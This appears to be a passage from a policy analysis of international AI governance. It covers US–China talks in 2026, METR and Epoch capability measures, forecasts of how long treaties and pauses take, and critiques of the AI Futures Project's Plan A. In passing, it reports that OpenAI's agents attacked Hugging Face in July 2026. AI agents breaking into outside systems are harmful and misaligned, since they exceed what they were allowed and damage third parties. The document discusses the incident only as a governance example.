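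Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and what a human must do. Until they define the human's role, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might technically satisfy the agreement.

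The promised round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. Three days before that date, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. They may have held it quietly or postponed it.

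The incident channel also seems to be largely unimplemented. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By 5 December, 71 days had passed since the announcement, as long as the 1963 hotline took from signature to its first test messages. But in 1963 the two governments had already agreed on the equipment when they signed.

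The main problem this time is likely to be setting up procedures rather than equipment. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thinks an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

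The choice of threshold matters for incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which did not cause that kind of physical harm. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Triolo's rule would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

### What do the capability measures show?

METR's "time horizon" measures how long a task an AI model can handle. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

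chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*k*)

Here *k* reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the task length equals the horizon, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The model may finish them much faster.

Real jobs are often messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can usually be scored automatically. A model that fails half the time would also be of limited use unless someone checked its work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks do not test such long work well.

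To combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so that

expected score on a test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (model capability − test difficulty)))

where *s* reflects how well the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with a score of 150 is not 20% more capable than one with 125. The index also covers only abilities that somebody has built a test for, and developers may train their models with the popular tests in mind.

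The next table lists some leading models next to what governments were doing at about the same time.

| Model | Date | METR 50% horizon | Epoch index | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 | Bletchley and Woodside meetings, eight months later |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 | Lima understanding, a month earlier |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – | Paris summit |
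| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 | UN creates its panel and dialogue |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – | New Delhi summit |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | US–China talks revive in May |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 | US–China agreement on a dialogue and channel |

The horizons up to GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The two later horizons come from METR's updated tracker and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* of June 2026. The index scores come from two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

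Estimates of the horizon's recent doubling time range from about three to four months. Epoch's index, by contrast, has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious acceleration in 2026. Both measures can be right, because a steady gain on Epoch's scale could correspond to repeated doublings of task length.

To see how far diplomacy is behind, it makes more sense to compare how long things take, because declarations and summits can't be converted into index points or time horizons. The United States and China apparently held no substantial AI talks between November 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from at most an hour to at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings.

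Some agreements don't have to keep up with those doublings, though. An incident channel could work as well for a model with a 100-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon, provided someone noticed the incident and answered the message. Governments can therefore build channels slowly if they finish before they need them, but they would have to tighten any cap on training about as fast as algorithms improve.

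### Are governments falling behind?

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that the obstacles to AI agreements are structural. The United States has many of the leading companies and little reason to accept international limits on them when it could regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Governments also have much less money and expertise than the companies. The UK promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major private laboratory spends in a week. Chatham House thinks a lasting system of governance may emerge only after a crisis.

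Chatham House's claim that the US government prefers to shield companies from any regulation now looks dated, because Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal safety controls on 29 September 2026. The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary and applies only to American companies, so the objection about international limits still stands. But auditors inside the companies might make it easier to create the reporting system that Triolo says an incident channel needs.

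Companies can move even faster. On 12 September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and within days OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators.

Optimists can also point to how quickly governments reacted to events in 2026. The US and China agreed on the dialogue and channel less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about ten weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. Officials were already discussing a channel in May, so the attack cannot have started the process, but it may have helped them finish. Even a modest result may be useful. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that some experts valued the September summit's working groups because they could keep problems from escalating.

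I find the speed less encouraging than it appears. The two governments moved fastest on exchanging information, as governments did after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl. Even there, they have left the difficult details for later. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Still, the long delay before May 2026 was mostly a political choice. If both governments had wanted a channel in 2024, they could probably have set one up by the end of that year.

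Limits on AI development would be much harder to agree on, partly because the United States and China may want different things from them. Scott Kennedy of CSIS says China sees several AI races, including robotics and manufacturing, while the United States concentrates on building AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. If so, China might see a limit on the most advanced systems as a solution to an American problem and ask for something in return, such as access to chips. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the US State Department, doubts that China is so uninterested in the most advanced systems. He thinks Chinese companies are behind because they lack computing power. If that is the reason, a limit might suit China by giving it time to catch up, but it would be harder for Washington to accept.

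On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter chip controls, including restrictions on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

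## Could any form of coordination be set up within a fast or moderate takeoff?

If the leading governments were willing, they could probably announce matching pauses within weeks of a takeoff starting and set up a hotline within a year. They probably could not finish a new treaty with inspections within three years. They could gain time by pausing first and negotiating the treaty afterwards, but only if the pause held until they finished.

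### How long might an agreement on AI training take?

In 2023 Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training. The agreement would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous goals. It would also include inspections of data centres, activity logs on chips and joint controls on chip exports.

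Guest started counting from a "risk awareness moment", when political leaders and the public become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. He then looked at how long five groups of earlier agreements had taken.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
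| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. More than 40% of that comes from the IAEA group, and without that group the average would be 3.3 years. The IAEA group is also the least like an emergency, because its countries were opening civilian plants to inspectors rather than trying to stop an immediate danger. For each country, Guest counted from the date it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect.

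Guest estimated that it would take four years to get from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He went slightly below the average mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry, though he also thought they might delay while they learned which limits would work. His estimate is close to the median of 4 years 9 months from the start of talks to signature for the seven arms-control treaties that entered into force.

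Guest gave a 70% chance that within six months of signature the agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. This assumes negotiators would work out verification during the talks. He had not studied how long verification takes to set up, and he thought two more months of work might move his estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%. The lower end seems more realistic, since engineers expect to need one or two years just to get monitoring equipment ready, unless they start well before signature.

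Another researcher, who built a longer forecast on Guest's work, first expected the talks to take only one to two years, especially if governments agreed in principle and left the details for later. But the researcher used Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question in more depth. The forecast allowed 6 to 12 months to put full oversight into practice, or perhaps one to three months with enough preparation.

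### What are the chances of finishing in time?

Guest pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. A curve with a median of four years and a 90% interval of two to eight gives

chance of signature within *t* years = Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

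| Length of takeoff | Chance of signature before it ends, starting when it begins | Chance if the process starts two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Practically zero | 5% |
| 4 months | Practically zero | 10% |
| 12 months | 0.05% | 25% |
| 18 months | 1% | 38% |
| 36 months | 25% | 70% |

These percentages come from fitting a curve to Guest's interval, and he did not publish them. The smallest ones, such as the 1 in 2,000 chance of signing within a year, are not very reliable because they depend on the exact shape of the curve far from its middle.

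The curve also assumes that governments eventually reach an agreement. Guest gave about a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously, even after a risk awareness moment and with advocates pushing hard. Multiplying by 40% reduces the 38% in the table to about 15%, and the 25% for a 36-month takeoff to about 10%.

The result for an 18-month takeoff also depends heavily on how much fear speeds up the talks. If the other researcher's first guess of one to two years were a 90% interval, which the researcher did not claim, the chance of signing within 18 months would be about 60% instead of 1%. The chance of signing within 12 months would still be 5%.

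### Which kinds of agreement would fit?

The next table compares six instruments with the five test durations. It assumes that governments are willing, start work only when the takeoff begins, and have no earlier AI agreement to build on. "Announced" means governments have publicly accepted the terms, "binding" means the terms have legal force, and "verified" means others can check whether the main promise is being kept. The entries are judgements based on the historical intervals in the second column.

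| Instrument | Closest precedent | One week | 4 months | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Moscow–Washington line, 306 days from crisis to first test messages | Nothing new | Announced at best | Announced, binding and verified | Same | Same |
| Parallel pause | 1991 nuclear cuts, 8 days between the announcements | Announced by one side | Announced, partly verified | Same | Same | Same |
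| Political deal | Final Iran nuclear deal, 26 months from interim deal to effect | Nothing | Announced if narrow | Announced, partly verified | Same | Announced, perhaps verified |
| Security Council resolution | 4 days to 7 months | Announced and binding at best | Announced and binding | Announced and binding, partly verified | Same | Same |
| Small-group export controls | Chip equipment rules, 329 days | Nothing | Announced at best | Announced and binding, partly verified | Same | Same |
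| Treaty with inspections | New START, 2 years; Chemical Weapons Convention, 17 years | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Announced at best | Announced and binding at best; verified only with earlier groundwork |

A hotline counts as verified once both sides have tested it. For the parallel pause, "partly verified" means inspectors could confirm that large, known data centres had shut down. They could not rule out a smaller secret project, and they could not easily check a pause that let the chips keep running for customers.

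The United States and China must bargain before the Security Council can act, and the Council looks fast only because the table leaves out that bargaining. Controls agreed by a small group of countries can be binding within a year, but they mostly affect future chips.

The parallel pause is therefore the only measure likely to restrain AI development within four months if governments start with nothing prepared, though it is also the easiest to abandon. A political deal could add agreed terms and visits, but governments would have to keep it simple to finish it in that time.

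### Is history too pessimistic a guide?

Most past negotiators did not think that a few months' delay could be fatal. The 1991 nuclear cuts and the Syrian chemical weapons plan show how fast governments can move when they do feel pressed for time. But the vaccine patent waiver took 20 months during a pandemic. Urgency seems to have helped most when governments could use existing institutions or did not have to give up much, and an agreement to limit AI would have neither advantage.

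Guest allowed only about half a year for urgency. Someone could reasonably allow more, but the historical cases do not show how much.

Historical averages can also be too optimistic, because they leave out failures. Guest's five groups contain only agreements that governments completed, and so do the main studies of how long trade talks take. Suppose governments start ten negotiations. Five succeed, in a median of four years, and five never finish. A study of the successes would report four years, but a new negotiation would have only a 25% chance of success within that time. Guest looked hard for data on what share of proposed agreements governments conclude, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

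Unusually fast cases can also mislead, because people remember them for their speed and usually start counting the time when most of the work is already done.

| Case | Usual count | Count including earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 87 days | 5 years from the start of talks |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 306 days | About 5 years from an early proposal |
| Chernobyl notification treaty | 184 days | About 7 years from the 1979 accident that revived the subject |
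| Chip equipment controls | 329 days | About 4 years from the first Dutch restriction |
| Inspectors in Syria | 41 days | 16 years from the inspectorate's first inspection |
| New START | 2 years | Nearly 29 years from the first START proposal |

The longer counts are not a forecast either, because governments did not work on these subjects continuously and some of the early work may have been unnecessary. But the short counts are useful only for estimating what governments could do after similar preparation.

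If a takeoff began in 2028, governments would not have to start an AI agreement from nothing. The United States and China have been discussing AI risks on and off since 2023, and researchers have drafted a complete treaty. But neither government has adopted the draft, and both still have reasons to refuse it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

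### Can governments agree before they feel the danger?

Starting two years early would improve the odds considerably, but governments may not want to. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests and bad timing make meaningful agreements "nearly impossible" before the most powerful AI systems appear. Leicht thinks a political opening comes only when events change what governments want, and that good proposals cannot create one.

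Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major powers' fleets. The naval arms race had continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost and the good arguments against it. The powers stopped only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more warships.

Leicht also thinks that governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is for. Negotiators might spend a year on jobs and copyright, only for their leaders to decide that AI is mainly a military matter and send different officials to start again. Something similar happened to the EU's AI law, which officials began as a technical measure on a minor subject and which almost failed once AI became politically important.

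Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The United States and China revived their talks after a new model alarmed both governments, and they reached only a narrow agreement. The Vienna Convention is some evidence against the argument, because governments signed it before the science on CFCs was settled. But it imposed no limits, so it shows only that governments may be willing to sign early agreements that require little of them.

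Leicht recommends preparing short proposals that leaders could adopt separately during a crisis, perhaps at a late-night summit. More governments, including possible mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar, would also need to understand AI beforehand. Similarly, Guest thought his agreement was out of reach before a risk awareness moment, however hard its supporters worked, and his highest priority until then was developing ways to monitor computing.

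This approach depends on the crisis coming early. If the event that alarms governments happened in the third month of a four-month takeoff, they would have a month left. They could then announce a pause, use an existing hotline or pass a simple Security Council resolution, but could do little else.

### How long could a pause hold?

A pause would give governments time to negotiate, but it might become harder to maintain each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If one country secretly resumes development, the other has a "response window" in which to act before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. In the model, a cheating follower gains that advantage when it catches up with the paused leader.

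At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader's advances. As the gap closes, it has less to learn and slows down.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's AI improves, but a secret project that started later would have more computing power and catch up sooner.

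Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If monitoring would expose a secret project on average *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A caught cheater ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

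*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring costs 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of detections a month, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, detections a month.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed | Can the pause hold? |
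|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 a month | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 a month | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 a month | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 a month | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 a month | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the response window is 6.89 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. Changing the assumptions can change that date a lot.

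| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
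| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

These dates count from the start of the pause, so they are not takeoff lengths. Gan stresses that they are also not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and nobody knows how governments would value them. The idea that growing computing power shortens the response window is more convincing than any of the specific dates.

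The model may also make monitoring look too easy. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret project has only about a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that feared for its survival would want better odds. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring about 3.5 times as intense as either country would accept.

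In another version, Gan used the much higher risks of the underlying takeoff scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The pause could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes it credible.

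A pause meant to buy time for a full treaty would probably need to last well beyond 18.9 months. On the curve fitted to Guest's interval, the chance of signing a treaty is about 1% within 18.9 months and about 16% within 31.8 months. Governments could keep the response window from shrinking if they also stopped adding chips, since it shrinks only because computing power grows. That would be a much larger sacrifice for the companies and countries investing in data centres.

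### Does Plan A allow enough time?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, relies on an early pause of this kind. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the plan on 9 July. The AI Futures Project forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 without government action.

| Year in the scenario | Political step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
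| About the next three years | Governments build up inspections and account for nearly all AI computing |
| 2035 | They pause development at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts |

In the story that *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes, governments have roughly a year between their agreement and the date when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They manage by acting before the treaty is finished. Each country declares its computing power, all new training runs stop temporarily, and long negotiations follow. Since the early pause extends the takeoff, how quickly governments make the first announcement matters more than how quickly they complete the full treaty.

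Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the chance of failure before the 2035 pause began would be about one in three. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

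Friedman mainly objects that a shared danger does not settle who gains and who loses. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also doubts the three-year schedule for inspections, because many of the necessary systems do not exist yet and, according to the project's own assessment, core work has not started or is behind schedule.

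*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. In the real world they might not agree, and under the plan each country could disable the other's data centres.

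One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author thought that handling disputes case by case would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but slow disputes could leave less time to set up coordination. In Gan's example, if responding to cheating takes two months, the last workable date is month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

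The critique also questions whether China would think it needed a deal. It puts the American lead at about eight months and says that lead might narrow. The author replied that a narrower lead would give the United States more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually wants one.

The United States could also pause on its own, without waiting for a joint text, and then invite China to do the same. This might be less risky than it sounds. In Gan's model, a United States with a six-month lead could stop for up to 12 months before China overtook it. If China had not joined by then, the United States would have to restart or give up its lead.

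Friedman would prefer to start with narrow promises, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse. This might survive changes of leadership better than a grand bargain. But it would take longer to reach the limits that matter, so it suits the years before a takeoff better than an 18-month takeoff already under way.

### How would an agreement end?

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at nine earlier treaties, including START I, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit rules dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

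This is a bigger problem for AI, because most proposals to limit it aim to resume development once it is safe, and governments would have to agree on what "safe" means. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it might arrive while the danger remains, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a better measure of the danger, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the systems allowed under the limit would be less capable than later ones.

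Finke recommends leaving this question until the limits are in place. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

This could shorten the first negotiation, since governments would not have to define safe AI before they stopped developing it. The end date could help too, because agreements without one have taken about twice as long to negotiate. But no pause in Gan's examples could hold for five years. The two are not directly comparable, since Finke describes a limit on training rather than a complete pause. Even so, governments would probably need to review the limits well before the fifth year.

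Finke bases the notice period on how long a country outside the agreement would need to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had just started building. If the outsider advanced through better software instead, four months might be too long to wait. A shorter period would let members react sooner but give the remaining members less warning of a departure.
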